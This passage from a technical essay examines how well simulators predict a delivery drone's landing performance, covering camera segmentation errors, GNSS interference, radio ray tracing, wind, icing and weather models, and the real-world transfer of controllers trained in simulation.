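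On real drone photographs, the network correctly labelled 98 per cent of building pixels and 96 per cent of tree pixels, but only 62 per cent of the pixels it labelled as road were road. In deep shadow, it sometimes confused buildings with dark walkways, which the program treats as safe to land on. In real suburban video, the program chose open grass in 94 per cent of frames. The benchmark had no separate class for people, which would be the most important class for a delivery drone.

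Only 2.5 per cent of the pixels that the network labelled as small obstacles counted as correct. Banerjee and Faieghi attribute this largely to the human labels, which omitted kerbs and other small objects that the network had found. Such labelling errors can distort the results of tests on real images. A renderer avoids them because it produces exact labels automatically.

For the delivery drone, synthetic images are best at exposing errors that depend on how things are arranged. The maker can move a bicycle towards the landing spot in small steps, hide half of it behind a hedge, change the angle of the sun or tilt the camera, and record when the network fails. It can then check the worst cases with a real bicycle.

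Testing for errors that depend on appearance requires real images from the drone's own camera. A pond covered in duckweed may look like a lawn, a glass table may be almost invisible from above, and a child in a green coat may blend into the grass. A renderer can reproduce these cases only if someone has thought of them and modelled their materials well. The maker could photograph such scenes with dummies in place of children, render matching copies and compare the network's errors on each pair. If the network misses real dummies in the shade but finds the rendered ones, simulated landings in shady gardens should not count as evidence until the maker has corrected the renderer.

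## Satellite navigation and radio links under interference

Cameras guide the delivery drone only during the landing. It depends on three radio systems to reach the customer's address. A satellite navigation receiver works out position and time from GPS and similar signals. A command link, often over the mobile phone network, lets an operator follow the flight and call off a landing. Another receiver picks up the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast, so the drone can keep out of their way. Those aircraft mostly get their positions from satellites, so detecting traffic also depends on satellite navigation.

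### What simple radio models leave out

A typical simulator takes the drone's true position and adds a random error of a metre or two, drawn afresh for each reading. It treats the command link as either up or down, or calculates signal strength from distance. Hossen, Gurses and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Development in UAV Network Digital Twins with a Flexible Simulation Framework*, give the usual formula for the loss in free space:

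loss in decibels = 20 · log₁₀(D) + 20 · log₁₀(f) − 147.55

Here D is the distance in metres and f is the frequency in hertz. Every 10 decibels (dB) is a factor of ten in power, so doubling the distance reduces the received power by 6 dB, a factor of four.

The formula describes two antennas in empty space. Among houses, the receiver also picks up echoes from walls and roofs, an effect engineers call multipath. An echo that arrives half a wavelength behind the direct signal can nearly cancel it, and a few centimetres further on the signal may be strong again. Because an echo travels further than the direct signal, it also makes a satellite navigation receiver miscalculate its distance from the satellite for as long as the drone stays near the wall.

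The drone itself also degrades reception. When it banks, its body, legs or parcel may come between an antenna and the transmitter. Its electronics add radio noise only centimetres from a receiver that gets about 10⁻¹⁶ watts from each satellite. If the computer that runs the landing networks emits more noise once it starts processing images, the position estimate will become less accurate just as the landing begins.

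Outside interference can also disrupt satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver cannot determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make the receiver report a false position, sometimes without warning.

### How often aircraft lose satellite navigation

Interference is now too common for a test campaign to leave out. Airliners in the data programme run by IATA, the airlines' trade association, lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 56.1 times in 2024, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, or about one loss for every 18 flights.

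Counts of spoofing vary widely, and IATA is still developing a measure of it. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites an EASA figure of about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The training company FlightSafety cites an FAA figure from June 2025 of 900 reports a day worldwide. At that rate there would be about 330,000 a year, so the two agencies are evidently counting different things.

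In March 2026, EASA and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, published a joint action plan against interference. They describe it as a regular occurrence, worst near conflict zones but noticeable well beyond them. On the evening of 9 November 2026, interference affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). HEXBIRD, a flight-data site, counted about 80 aircraft that lost GPS within 19 minutes (*GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, 2026). GPSJAM, a public daily map of interference, stayed green, so a manufacturer that took its interference rates from that map would have missed the event.

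None of these rates applies directly to a delivery drone. The horizon is about 360 km away for an airliner at 10 km, but about 36 km away for a drone at 100 m. The drone is therefore in view of a hundredth of the area and of far fewer distant jammers. But it flies much closer to small jammers, such as the "privacy devices" some drivers use to block tracking of their vehicles. EASA points out that aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation, but airliners can fall back on pilots, ground beacons and accurate inertial sensors.

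Even a low rate of interference would matter. If interference affects one flight hour in 1,000, the SAIL V limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour allows at most one catastrophe per 10,000 flight hours under interference. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 flight hours under interference without a catastrophe.

### Failures that come together

Real interference persists and affects several functions at once, whereas most simulators apply errors to one reading and one system at a time. According to IATA, an airliner affected by interference may lose its position, its terrain warnings, the position it broadcasts to others, its collision avoidance system and its data link to controllers.

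Two systems that serve as each other's fallback offer less protection if their failures share a cause. Suppose a drone flies home by satellite navigation if it loses the command link, and its operator steers it over the link if it loses satellite navigation. If each fails in one flight hour in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in a million hours. But if one satellite outage in ten also disables the link, perhaps because the link gets its timing from the satellites, both fail about once in 10,000 hours. A simulator that draws the two failures independently will produce a rate 100 times too low.

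Simulating only ten-second satellite outages would make outages look harmless, because position error grows with the length of the outage. Without satellites, an autopilot can still estimate its position from its accelerometers, but a constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½ · b · t² after time t. With an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², the estimate is off by 0.5 m after ten seconds, 18 m after a minute and 16 km after half an hour. IATA found that receivers exposed to interference needed more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

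Another weakness of a learned function is that it may adapt to the simulated noise. Suppose the descent network receives the autopilot's position estimate along with the images. If that estimate jitters randomly around the true position during training, the network may learn to rely on averaging, which cannot remove an error shared by all the estimates being averaged, such as one caused by a signal reflecting off a wall. A spoofed position may also drift away smoothly, with less jitter than a genuine one. If the network has learned to treat jitter as a sign of a bad signal, it will give the false position more weight than the true one.

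### Ray tracing

Ray tracing uses a three-dimensional model of a place instead of the distance formula. A program follows the radio waves along direct and reflected paths through the model and adds up what arrives at the receiver. This can predict shadows and echoes in a particular street, provided the model contains whatever causes them.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Site-specific Channel Modeling Based on Remote-Sensing Maps*, used satellite images to model the radio channel at a specific site and compared the model with about two minutes of signals from a drone flying at 150 m. Correcting the model with these measurements reduced its typical error in signal loss from 5.45 to 4.35 dB. The model left out pedestrians, vehicles and vegetation, and the team attributes many of its missing echoes to this.

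Errors can be much larger. In *TiamiTwin* (2026), a model of a radio system for sensing drones overestimated the received power by about 12 dB, a factor of 16. Ray tracing also underestimated how widely the echoes were spread in time, giving 191 nanoseconds, 68 per cent below the measured value.

The calculation can go wrong even when the map is right. A drone above the rooftops is in view of many base stations at once. One of them carries its link and the others interfere, so the quality of the link depends on a ratio:

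signal quality = power from the serving station / (power from all other stations + noise)

Masrur and Güvenç (2026), in *Missed Interferers in Ray-Traced Radio Maps*, tested how well a popular ray tracer, Sionna RT, calculates this ratio over Raleigh in North Carolina. To draw a map, the program sends out a fixed number of rays in all directions and records which map squares they cross. The expected number of direct rays per square is

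n = N · a · Δh / (4π · d³)

where N is the number of rays, a the area of the square, Δh the drone's height above the transmitting antenna and d the distance between them. The rays thin out with the square of the distance, and a horizontal square also presents a narrower target from further away, which gives the cube.

With 10 million rays per transmitter, only 7 per cent of the 5 m squares between 2.2 and 2.5 km from the transmitter received a ray at an altitude of 50 m, although nearly all had a clear view of it. The program therefore missed most of the distant interference. At an altitude of 100 m, its map showed signal quality above a chosen threshold in 63.7 per cent of the airspace, whereas a direct calculation for every square gave 37.5 per cent. Using ten times as many rays barely helped, and covering distances of up to 6 km at an altitude of 50 m would take 16 billion rays per transmitter.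 The comparison shows a fault in the sampling but does not establish the true coverage, because nobody checked the 37.5 per cent figure with a drone flight.

### Testing real radios indoors

A channel emulator allows tests with real radios. It is cabled between two radios and alters the signal as the air would, by delaying and weakening it, adding echoes and shifting its frequency to imitate movement. Saeizadeh, Gemmi and colleagues (2026), in *xCHEM*, built one that can reproduce the delay of a signal travelling up to 5 km. Its typical errors were about 10 picoseconds in delay and 0.11 dB in attenuation.

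Those figures do not show that the settings match a real street, so *MIRAGE* (2026) calls for separate validation of the emulator and the channel model. If the settings come from a ray tracer that is 12 dB too optimistic, even an accurate emulator will reproduce that error.

For satellite navigation, engineers can also record the raw radio signals in a real street and replay them through a cable into the drone's receiver. The recording preserves the street's echoes and interference, including how long they last. But like stored camera images, the recorded signals stay the same when a wrong position estimate makes the drone change course.

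Engineers can test a whole drone in a shielded chamber, a metal room lined with material that absorbs radio waves. They can measure how much noise the drone's motors and computers add, and rotate the drone to find the angles at which its body blocks an antenna. The walls also keep test signals from misleading receivers outside. However, the chamber lacks the radio reflections found on a street, so it cannot replace outdoor tests.

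### AERPAW and its digital twin

AERPAW is an outdoor testbed in North Carolina with radio towers and programmable drones. It also has a software replica, which its operators call a digital twin. Researchers develop an experiment in the twin, and the operators then run the same software on real drones.

Gürses and Sichitiu (2026), in *ACHEM*, distinguish three levels at which engineers can emulate a radio link: data packets, digitised radio signals, and radio-frequency signals sent through cables. AERPAW's emulator works with digitised signals, so the real radio software runs unchanged while a simulated autopilot supplies the drone's position. *Advancing Experimental Platforms for UAV Communications* (2024) describes an additional set-up that connects a physical radio to a commercial channel emulator.

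A 2023 student contest allows a direct comparison between the twin and real flights. Each team programmed a drone to find a hidden transmitter within ten minutes by measuring its signal. Kudyba, Mandapaka and colleagues (2024), in *A UAV-assisted Wireless Localization Challenge on AERPAW*, explain that the twin reproduced the drone's flight quite accurately because both ran the same autopilot software. Its much cruder radio model used the free-space formula with 10 dB of random noise, while real signals often dropped by 30 to 40 dB. According to the formula, a drone would have to fly 30 to 100 times further away to lose that much.

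These are the three best teams' final errors, averaged over three hiding places:

| Team | Error in the twin | Error in real flight |
|---|---|---|
| New York University | 2.6 m | 68.3 m |
| University of North Texas | 27.7 m | 47.8 m |
| University of Georgia | 29.6 m | 66.6 m |

The New York team tuned its search method in the digital twin and won easily there, but came last of the three teams in real flights. The North Texas team noticed that the twin's signals had too little noise, added a step to average several readings, and won the real contest. Three flights per team are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the twin's results clearly overstated how well all three worked.

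Masrur, Özdemir and colleagues (2025) published the contest's data in *Collection*. The signal stayed fairly stable in the digital twin but fluctuated strongly in flight, even at similar distances. The causes the team names include echoes, deep fades and blockage by the drone's own body.

Ray tracing of the same site came closer. *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) reports that it followed the overall rise and fall of the measured signal. But the researchers had first shifted the simulated values to fit the measurements, so the comparison did not test the absolute signal strength. The match was worse while the drone hovered, because the simulation kept the drone's orientation fixed, while small tilts changed the real signal. Two antennas on the same tower also differed by about 10 dB. The delivery drone hovers over every garden before it lands, so its maker would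 need to model those tilts.

In *Bridging Simulation and Reality*, Masrur and Güvenç (2025) trained a neural network on simulated signals alone to locate a transmitter used in a contest, then tested it on recordings from real flights. With a free-space model, its average error was 48 m. When the simulation included ground reflections, the drone's tilt and the shadows of its legs, the error fell to 16 m, or 18 m according to the abstract. These averages cover only two transmitter positions, and across five different flight paths the error was 35 m. The better model predicted only about nine in ten signal readings to within 22 dB, a factor of more than 100 in power. That was accurate enough for training but would be far too inaccurate for estimating how often a command link fails.

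Outdoor testbeds can rarely reproduce the worst interference, because jamming satellite navigation in the open is illegal almost everywhere outside a few government-run trials. The maker of the delivery drone would have to test its receivers by cable and in a chamber, and record how long they take to recover and which functions fail together. It could then use those measurements in the landing simulator instead of independent noise.

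## Wind, icing and poor visibility in simulation

Weather can disrupt a drone's landing in several ways at once. A gust may push the drone sideways while rain blurs its camera, and in winter ice may form on its rotors. A simulator needs a separate model for each effect.

### Random gusts for aircraft in open air

Engineers usually simulate turbulence as filtered random noise. A program generates random numbers with no pattern, and a filter smooths them until slow and fast gusts have realistic strengths. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, gives the filter of the widely used Dryden model for gusts along the direction of flight:

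H(s) = σ · √(2L / (πV)) · 1 / (1 + (L/V) · s)

Here σ is the strength of the gusts, L their typical length, V the airspeed and s the frequency variable. L/V is roughly the time the aircraft takes to cross a gust. For gusts 10 m long, that is 0.4 seconds at the delivery drone's top speed of 25 m/s.

The von Kármán model takes the same inputs as the Dryden model but distributes the gusts' power across frequencies more realistically. At high frequencies, doubling the frequency divides the power by about 3.2, compared with 4 in the Dryden model. *Physics Informed Reconstruction of Four-Dimensional Atmospheric Wind Fields Using Multi-UAS Swarm Observations* (2026) uses the von Kármán model because it matches low-altitude measurements better and still runs on an ordinary workstation. European certification rules for large aeroplanes use both von Kármán turbulence and single smooth gusts.

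Both models treat turbulence as a frozen pattern that the aircraft flies through. This suits an airliner, but *Wind Estimation Using Quadcopter Motion* (2019) points out that the Dryden filters produce no turbulence when the average airspeed is zero. A drone hovering in a steady 5 m/s wind still has an airspeed of 5 m/s. But if it hovers behind a house, the average wind may be close to zero while gusts come round both corners, and the model would then simulate still air.

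*Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations* (2019) cites measurements from small drones over open land that agreed well with both models, so the drone's small size is not the main problem.

### Wind around buildings

When wind hits a house, it speeds up around the edges and leaves a swirling wake behind. Standard turbulence models such as von Kármán don't include these structures, and Vuppala, Paul and Kara (2025), in *Urban Wind Field Effects on the Flight Dynamics of Fixed-Wing Drones*, warn that such models underestimate the local effects. AIN's *Wind gusts around city buildings could threaten small aircraft* (2023) describes simulations of a delivery quadrotor and an eight-rotor air taxi. Gusts changed the rotors' thrust most when the aircraft flew slowly or hovered near buildings, both of which a delivery drone does at every house.

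A small eddy can also hit some rotors and miss others. Each of the delivery drone's four rotors carries about 25 newtons. Suppose the rotors sit 70 cm either side of the drone's centre line, and an updraught raises the thrust of the two on one side by 10 per cent. The extra 5 newtons produce a torque of 3.5 newton metres, which starts to roll the drone over. A simulator that calculates the wind only at the drone's centre would show no torque.

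### Large-eddy simulation

Large-eddy simulation calculates the wind from the equations of fluid motion. The program divides the air into cells and computes every eddy that spans several cells. It represents smaller eddies only by their average effect, as a kind of extra friction. The calculation then produces vortices and wakes, provided the model contains the buildings that cause them.

The computing time depends on the size of the cells. Huang simulated a block of air 200 m long, 200 m wide and 100 m high with 8.4 million cells, each about 78 cm across. Simulating ten minutes of usable wind took about 20 hours on 16 processor threads. The delivery drone would be less than three of these cells wide, so the simulation could not resolve eddies that hit only one rotor. Halving the width of the cells would take about 16 times as much computing, because there would be eight times as many cells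 and the time steps would have to be half as long.

City-scale simulations are coarser. *Urban Wind Effects on UAV Operations in Building-Dense Low-Altitude Airspace* (2026) uses cells 20 m wide. It compares one run with laser measurements of the wind in Beijing, calls this a qualitative check, and leaves validation for drones to later work.

Huang did not compare the simulated wind field with measured wind. The field's average speed matched the textbook profile for wind over open ground to within 3.3 per cent, but this is weak validation, because the program continually nudged the wind towards that profile and so nearly guaranteed the match.

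The computed wind differs from the standard models near the ground. At a height of 1.2 m, the vertical gusts in Huang's simulation were about a fifth as strong as the horizontal ones, whereas they were equally strong in the study's von Kármán version. The simulation's grid cells are too coarse to give an exact ratio at that height. *Assessment of low-altitude atmospheric turbulence models for aircraft aeroelasticity* (2019) also found that vertical gusts in a large-eddy simulation deviated significantly from the von Kármán model.

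### Controllers in five kinds of simulated wind

In a study published in October 2026, Huang tested whether such differences affect a learned controller. Huang trained neural networks by trial and error to hold a 0.83 kg racing quadrotor in a hover 1 m above the ground. Each network trained in one of five conditions: still air, single gusts, von Kármán turbulence, the same turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, or large-eddy wind. Huang then tested every network in all five conditions.

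Two conventional controllers served as a comparison. A PID controller, the industry standard, corrects according to the size of the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A geometric controller calculates its corrections from the drone's full orientation in three dimensions. These are the typical position errors in three of the five test conditions, with the share of 50 flights that crashed:

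| Controller | Still air | Von Kármán | Large-eddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained in still air | 0.31 m (6%) | 0.31 m (8%) | 0.31 m (10%) |
| Network trained in single gusts | 0.29 m (0%) | 0.29 m (2%) | 0.30 m (2%) |
| Network trained in von Kármán turbulence | 0.31 m (8%) | 0.32 m (8%) | 0.33 m (14%) |
| Network trained with added vortices | 0.30 m (2%) | 0.29 m (0%) | 0.29 m (0%) |
| Network trained in large-eddy wind | 0.30 m (4%) | 0.29 m (2%) | 0.29 m (0%) |
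| PID | 0.31 m (0%) | 0.87 m (100%) | 0.87 m (100%) |
| Geometric | 0.29 m (0%) | 0.14 m (0%) | 0.14 m (0%) |

Replacing von Kármán turbulence with large-eddy wind hardly changed the results. Adding any wind changed the ranking completely, because the PID controller, which never crashed in still air, crashed every time in wind. Huang attributes the crashes mainly to the controller's settings, which came from a 27 g drone. The geometric controller, tuned for the racing drone, was the most accurate in every wind. Its larger error in still air comes from the climb, since those flights ended as soon as the drone reached the target.

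The crash rates do not support Huang's conclusion that training with single gusts, which needs the least computation, ranked first in every test. In three of the four windy tests, the network trained with added vortices had no crashes and the one trained with single gusts crashed in one flight in 50. On the 27 g drone, in von Kármán turbulence at 8 m/s, the network trained with vortices had the highest crash rate, 58 per cent, and the one trained in still air had the lowest, 36 per cent. Neither single gusts nor more realistic wind brought a consistent benefit in training.

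The study also left out much of what makes wind near houses difficult to fly in. Its simulated wind blew over open ground and acted only on the drone's centre, so an uneven gust could not tilt the drone. The simulator, gym_pybullet_drones, omits motor lag, which matters when a controller has to react to a gust. By the rule of three, even 50 flights without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 6 per cent. Huang states that the study involved no flight tests and that its conclusions about real flight are therefore inferences.

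### Icing

Ice adds weight and drag and reduces lift and thrust. *Experiment ices award for aviation weather team* (Biberdorf, 2023) cites an average of four accidents and five deaths a year. Flying into severe icing to collect data is dangerous, and the right clouds are hard to find. For *Supercooled Large Droplet Icing Flight Research Program*, NASA flew around the Great Lakes for three winters to measure one type of icing.

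Engineers use icing programs to calculate where ice will form on a wing. The program computes the airflow around the wing, tracks water droplets through it to find where they land, and uses the flow of heat to calculate how much of the water freezes. It then adds the ice to the shape of the wing and repeats the calculation, because the ice has changed the airflow.

Supercooled large droplets make icing harder to simulate. They are liquid drops below freezing point that can reach 2 mm across, while ordinary icing droplets reach about 0.1 mm. A drop ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass, so it follows the air around the wing less easily. It may land further back, splash or run along the surface before it freezes, and ice can then form behind the heated or inflatable parts that protect the front edge. A ridge of such ice brought down an ATR 72 airliner near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994,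 killing all 68 people on board (Łysoń, 2026, *Zwykła chmura potrafi obejść zabezpieczenia samolotu*).

Papadakis, Rachman and colleagues (2003) noted in *Experimental Study of Supercooled Large Droplet Impingement Effects* that engineers had tested icing programs extensively for ordinary droplets but had not validated them for large ones. In 2014, the FAA added requirements for large droplets, now known as Appendix O. Bartkus and Lee (2026) write in *Icing Physics Studies Using the 3D SIDRM Test Article* that newer rules have increased the need for better icing simulation, which requires experimental data for validation.

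NASA's Glenn Research Center ran tests with large droplets in June 2026. Mann (2026), in *NASA Testing Aims at Supercooled Large Droplet Aviation Safety*, describes them as part of work on a rare but persistent hazard. Comoglio (2026), in *NASA Tests New Probes To Improve SLD Icing Certification Data*, says they were meant to help validate tools for certification under Appendix O. According to Łysoń, NASA was testing new probes in the artificial cloud of its icing tunnel. The probes measure drops larger than 45 micrometres in real time. NASA will compare their readings with a slower analysis of images and combine them with data from an instrument for smaller drops. It was still analysing the results in October.

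The June tests checked how well NASA can measure its cloud, which engineers need to know before they can validate any icing program. If they misjudge the size of the drops, they may reject a correct program or accept a wrong one, however carefully they measure the ice.

The maker of the delivery drone would probably exclude icing from the operational design domain. It would still have to show that the drone can detect unexpected ice, perhaps from the extra power it needs to hover, and land before it has too little thrust to stay airborne. A simulator could test that logic with a range of assumed thrust losses, but it could not establish how quickly real ice reduces thrust.

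### Rain, fog, snow and low sun

Two crashes show how hard it can be to establish what weather did to a sensor. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones cut their motors 66 m and 56 m above the company's test range in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report, explains that faulty lidar readings made the software treat the drones as landed, and that a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that American accident investigators recorded no rain in the area that day. Their finding on the cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, mentions only an incorrect altitude reading from the update.

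A simulator that gave the software the true altitude could not have revealed the fault, even if it simulated rain. The previous model, the MK27, also had two contact switches underneath and registered a landing only if two of its three sensors detected one. Rain and dust are unlikely to close both switches in mid-air. Amazon denies that keeping the switches would have prevented the crashes.

The effect of uniform fog is easier to calculate:

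contrast in the image / contrast without fog = e^(−3d / R)

Here d is the distance to the object and R is the visibility, taken as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 100 m, a camera keeps 55 per cent of the contrast from a height of 20 m and 17 per cent from 60 m. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice. If fog weakens it as much as visible light, about 30 per cent of the reflection expected in clear air returns from 20 m and 3 per cent from 60 m. Real fog is patchy, and it scatters some of the pulse straight back to the sensor, where this light may register as the ground.

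Other effects depend more on the particular camera. A raindrop on the lens blurs the same part of every image, so comparing successive frames helps less than it does with random noise. When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, a child 1 m tall casts a shadow almost 6 m long, and wet paving may reflect the sun into the lens. Snow can hide a pond or a flower bed, and the rotors may blow loose snow up around the drone just before it lands.

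Few of the studies of simulated images measured the effect of poor visibility, though one found that the runway detector did far worse at night. FLYING reports that Amazon tests how the MK30 searches for a landing spot in fog, but gives no error rates. The maker of the delivery drone would have to measure its own network's errors in each kind of weather before relying on simulated rain or fog.

### Extremes and test facilities

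A simulator's domain of validation is the set of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements. Its domain of extrapolation is any other condition in which they use it. Extreme weather usually falls in the domain of extrapolation, because it is rare and test crews avoid flying in it. For example, a manufacturer might validate its simulator in winds up to 6 m/s but want approval for winds up to 10 m/s. Drag would be almost three times as high at 10 m/s, so the motors might reach their limits, which they never did in the validation flights.

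Longer simulation campaigns cannot make up for gusts missing from the wind data. Huang's ten-minute wind recording contains about 165 independent samples of turbulence near the ground. If a violent gust occurs in one such sample in 1,000, the recording has about a 15 per cent chance of containing one. Ninety million simulated landings would replay the same ten minutes of wind. Huang acknowledges that the recording may under-represent rare extremes.

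Kombo, Haseli and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds*, flew a Crazyflie Brushless drone in front of a fan wall, which can produce strong wind on demand. In still air, the drone strayed 3.7 cm from a figure-eight under a controller that predicted its motion, 36 per cent less than under a PID controller. In a 5 m/s wind, it strayed 12.6 cm, only 4 per cent less than under the PID controller. With a version of the predictive controller that learned a correction for the wind during the flight, it strayed 10 cm.

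The team then placed a block in front of the fans to imitate a building. With the fans at 2.5 m/s, the drone under PID control strayed 14.4 cm in the block's wake, slightly more than the 13.2 cm in a uniform wind of 5 m/s. The comparison is rough because the drone flew a different path in the wake, but it suggests that a limit on average wind speed alone would not keep the delivery drone safe near houses.

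Kombo and colleagues also tested their models' predictions of flight in wind. A model trained only in simulation had an error of 49 cm/s when predicting the drone's velocity half a second ahead. Calibrating it with 29 minutes of real flight reduced the error to 19 cm/s, and learning the wind's effect during flight reduced it to 15 cm/s. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the model of the drone and its controller, which fits Huang's advice to work on motors and sensors before making turbulence more realistic.

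Air in a wind tunnel is smoother and better measured than air outdoors. *NASA's First New Wind Tunnel in 40 Years* (Ryan, 2026) describes a new facility that will test drone models on mounts and in free flight. Mounted tests measure the forces on a model at a known wind speed, while free-flight tests also show how the controller responds. A climate chamber can cool the battery or spray the camera with a known amount of water while a dummy lies in view. In a small chamber, however, wind from the rotors circulates and disturbs the flight.

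The maker could use these facilities to widen the domain of validation in steps, raising the wind speed behind a mock house and comparing the measured tilt and drift with the simulator's predictions each time. If the predictions stop matching the measurements at 8 m/s, the maker should set the operating limit below that until it has corrected the simulator.

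## What happened when controllers trained in simulation flew real aircraft

Networks trained in simulation have flown racing drones, palm-sized research drones and a fighter jet, despite errors in the simulated motion, sensing and weather. But training makes simulator errors more harmful than they would be for a conventional controller.

### How training exploits a simulator's errors

An engineer who designs a controller by hand usually knows which parts of the simulator to distrust and leaves a margin there. But a training program keeps any change to the network that raises the score, even if the score rose only because of an error in the simulator.

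Suppose the maker of the delivery drone rewards the descent network for landing quickly but softly in a simulation where the rotors can produce thrust of twice the drone's weight. The network may learn to descend at 5 m/s and brake at full thrust from a height of 1.3 m, which stops the drone exactly at the ground. If a weak battery cuts the real thrust by 15 per cent, the drone hits the ground at 2.7 m/s. An engineer would probably have made the drone start braking higher up, to leave a margin for weaker thrust.

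Even random simulator errors make trained controllers look better than they are, because training selects controllers whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 controllers would all land 30 cm from the target on average in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random error of typically 5 cm. The controller with the best simulated result will look about 16 cm better than it is, so the simulator reports 14 cm. A single hand-designed controller is as likely to be underrated as overrated. The maker should therefore test the finished network in a simulator that was not used in training, preferably one with separately written physics, although both simulators could still omit the same effect.

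Developers can also discourage some exploits through the reward. In simplified form, Schuck and colleagues used this one at each step to train a network to follow a path in Crazyflow:

reward = e^(−2d) − a · |tilt| − b · (command − hover command)² − c · (command − previous command)²

Here d is the distance from the target point, and a, b and c are weights. The last term penalises sudden changes of command. Without it, a network trained with unrealistically fast motors might learn to switch them between high and low power many times a second, which real motors cannot do. *ASTER* (Cao, Zhou and Li, 2026) trained a drone to fly loops with a weight hanging from a cable, and used a similar penalty to suppress commands the drone could not physically carry out. Such penalties work only against exploits that someone has anticipated.

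### Identification, randomisation and residual models

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate by fitting its parameters to flight data, which engineers call system identification. A program searches for the parameters that minimise

sum of |measured value − predicted value|²

over a recorded flight. To fit how the drone rotates, Schuck and colleagues replay the recorded commands through the model and adjust it until the predicted orientation matches the measured one. This does not work for position, because small errors build up until the simulated drone is far from the real one, so the team compares accelerations instead. They then check the model on different paths from those used for fitting. A good fit can still hide errors that cancel out. If the thrust is set too high, for example, the program may compensate with too much drag, and the model will be wrong at any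 speed where the two no longer balance.

Some of a simulator's parameters will be wrong, so domain randomisation varies them during training. The training program draws new values for each simulated flight, such as a mass between 9 and 12 kg, so the network cannot rely on any one value. The resulting controller is usually more cautious because it has to work across the whole range.

Cao and colleagues varied the mass of the hanging weight and the length of the cable by up to 20 per cent during training. They then tested the network in simulation on 200 random courses for each of several values, changing one parameter at a time. These are the shares of courses it completed:

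| Change from the standard value | Mass of the weight | Length of the cable |
|---|---|---|
| −40% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| −20% | 93% | 97% |
| None | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| +20% | 91.5% | 82.5% |
| +40% | 82% | 56% |

The network failed on more than one course in six when the cable was 20 per cent longer than standard, although training had covered that length. So a manufacturer can't assume that a network works throughout the range used in training. Randomisation also can't make up for an effect that the simulator lacks. For instance, varying mass or drag won't compensate for a missing reaction torque.

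A residual model can capture some missing effects without anyone having to identify them. Engineers fly the real drone, subtract the simulator's predictions from the measurements, and fit a second model to what is left over:

corrected acceleration = simulated acceleration + r(state, command)

The function r is the residual model, often a small network or another statistical fit. Engineers add it to the simulator and continue training. The model is reliable only near the speeds and angles the drone has flown. Further training may take the drone outside that range, and the team then has to collect new data and repeat the process.

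### Racing drones

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. Its neural network first learned to race in a simulator. The team then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, fitted residual models to the errors in the drone's motion and in its camera-based position estimates, and trained the network further with these models.

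Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four involved a collision with the opponent's drone, four involved a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. It collided with something in at least eight of 25 races, or almost a third. That rate is acceptable in racing, where a crash loses the race and perhaps destroys the drone, and training can favour speed over safety. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former human champions at a tournament in Abu Dhabi, using a single camera and reaching about 95 km/h. Both drones show that a network trained in simulation can fly a real aircraft close to its physical limits, but race wins are weak evidence of how rarely a drone would crash if it flew cautiously.

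### Crazyflow's networks without randomisation

If a simulator is accurate enough, domain randomisation may be unnecessary. Schuck and colleagues tested this by training networks in the Crazyflow simulator with fixed physical parameters, then flying them on a Crazyflie Brushless drone. The networks steered the drone around a slow and a fast figure-eight, five times each. With a standard training method, the typical position error was 16 mm on the slow path and 15 mm on the fast one. A second method, which uses the simulator's equations to calculate how each network parameter affects the flight, reduced the errors to 9 and 12 mm. Training took between 1.6 and 18 seconds.

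A conventional predictive controller using one of Crazyflow's models had errors of 14 and 19 mm, so much of the accuracy probably comes from the simulator rather than learning. The team also flew the network trained by the standard method on a different drone, with a low battery, with a propeller guard missing and with 11 g of added weight, about a quarter of the drone's mass. The added weight increased the error most, but the drone remained stable. Parcels could change the delivery drone's mass by a similar fraction.

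The networks in these tests set only the drone's tilt and total thrust, and a conventional controller turned those commands into motor speeds. When another network trained in Crazyflow commanded the rotors directly, the error on the fast figure-eight was 14.5 cm, about ten times as large. The two results are not fully comparable, because the second network flew a weaker drone and was trained only to reach a fixed point.

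In one test, someone threw a drone into the air and a computer on the ground trained a network to stabilise it before it hit the floor. The computer predicted the drone's state half a second ahead, trained the network for 0.37 seconds in simulated flights starting near that state, and sent the network's 276 parameters to the drone by radio. The drone recovered in 17 of 20 throws. It recovered in 16 of 20 with a propeller guard removed and a lighter battery, and in 17 of 20 when the training did not use the predicted state.

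These samples are too small to show whether any of the three versions is better than the others. Seventeen successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 62 and 97 per cent. Training in mid-air would also be awkward to certify. Nobody could test the network before it took control, so the authority would have to judge the training procedure instead.

Schuck and colleagues also flew the camera-guided network they had trained in a Gaussian splat of their flight space. It reached ten goals in a row. This is a good demonstration of transfer, but a network that fails one time in ten could easily do the same.

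### A hanging weight and an eight-rotor drone

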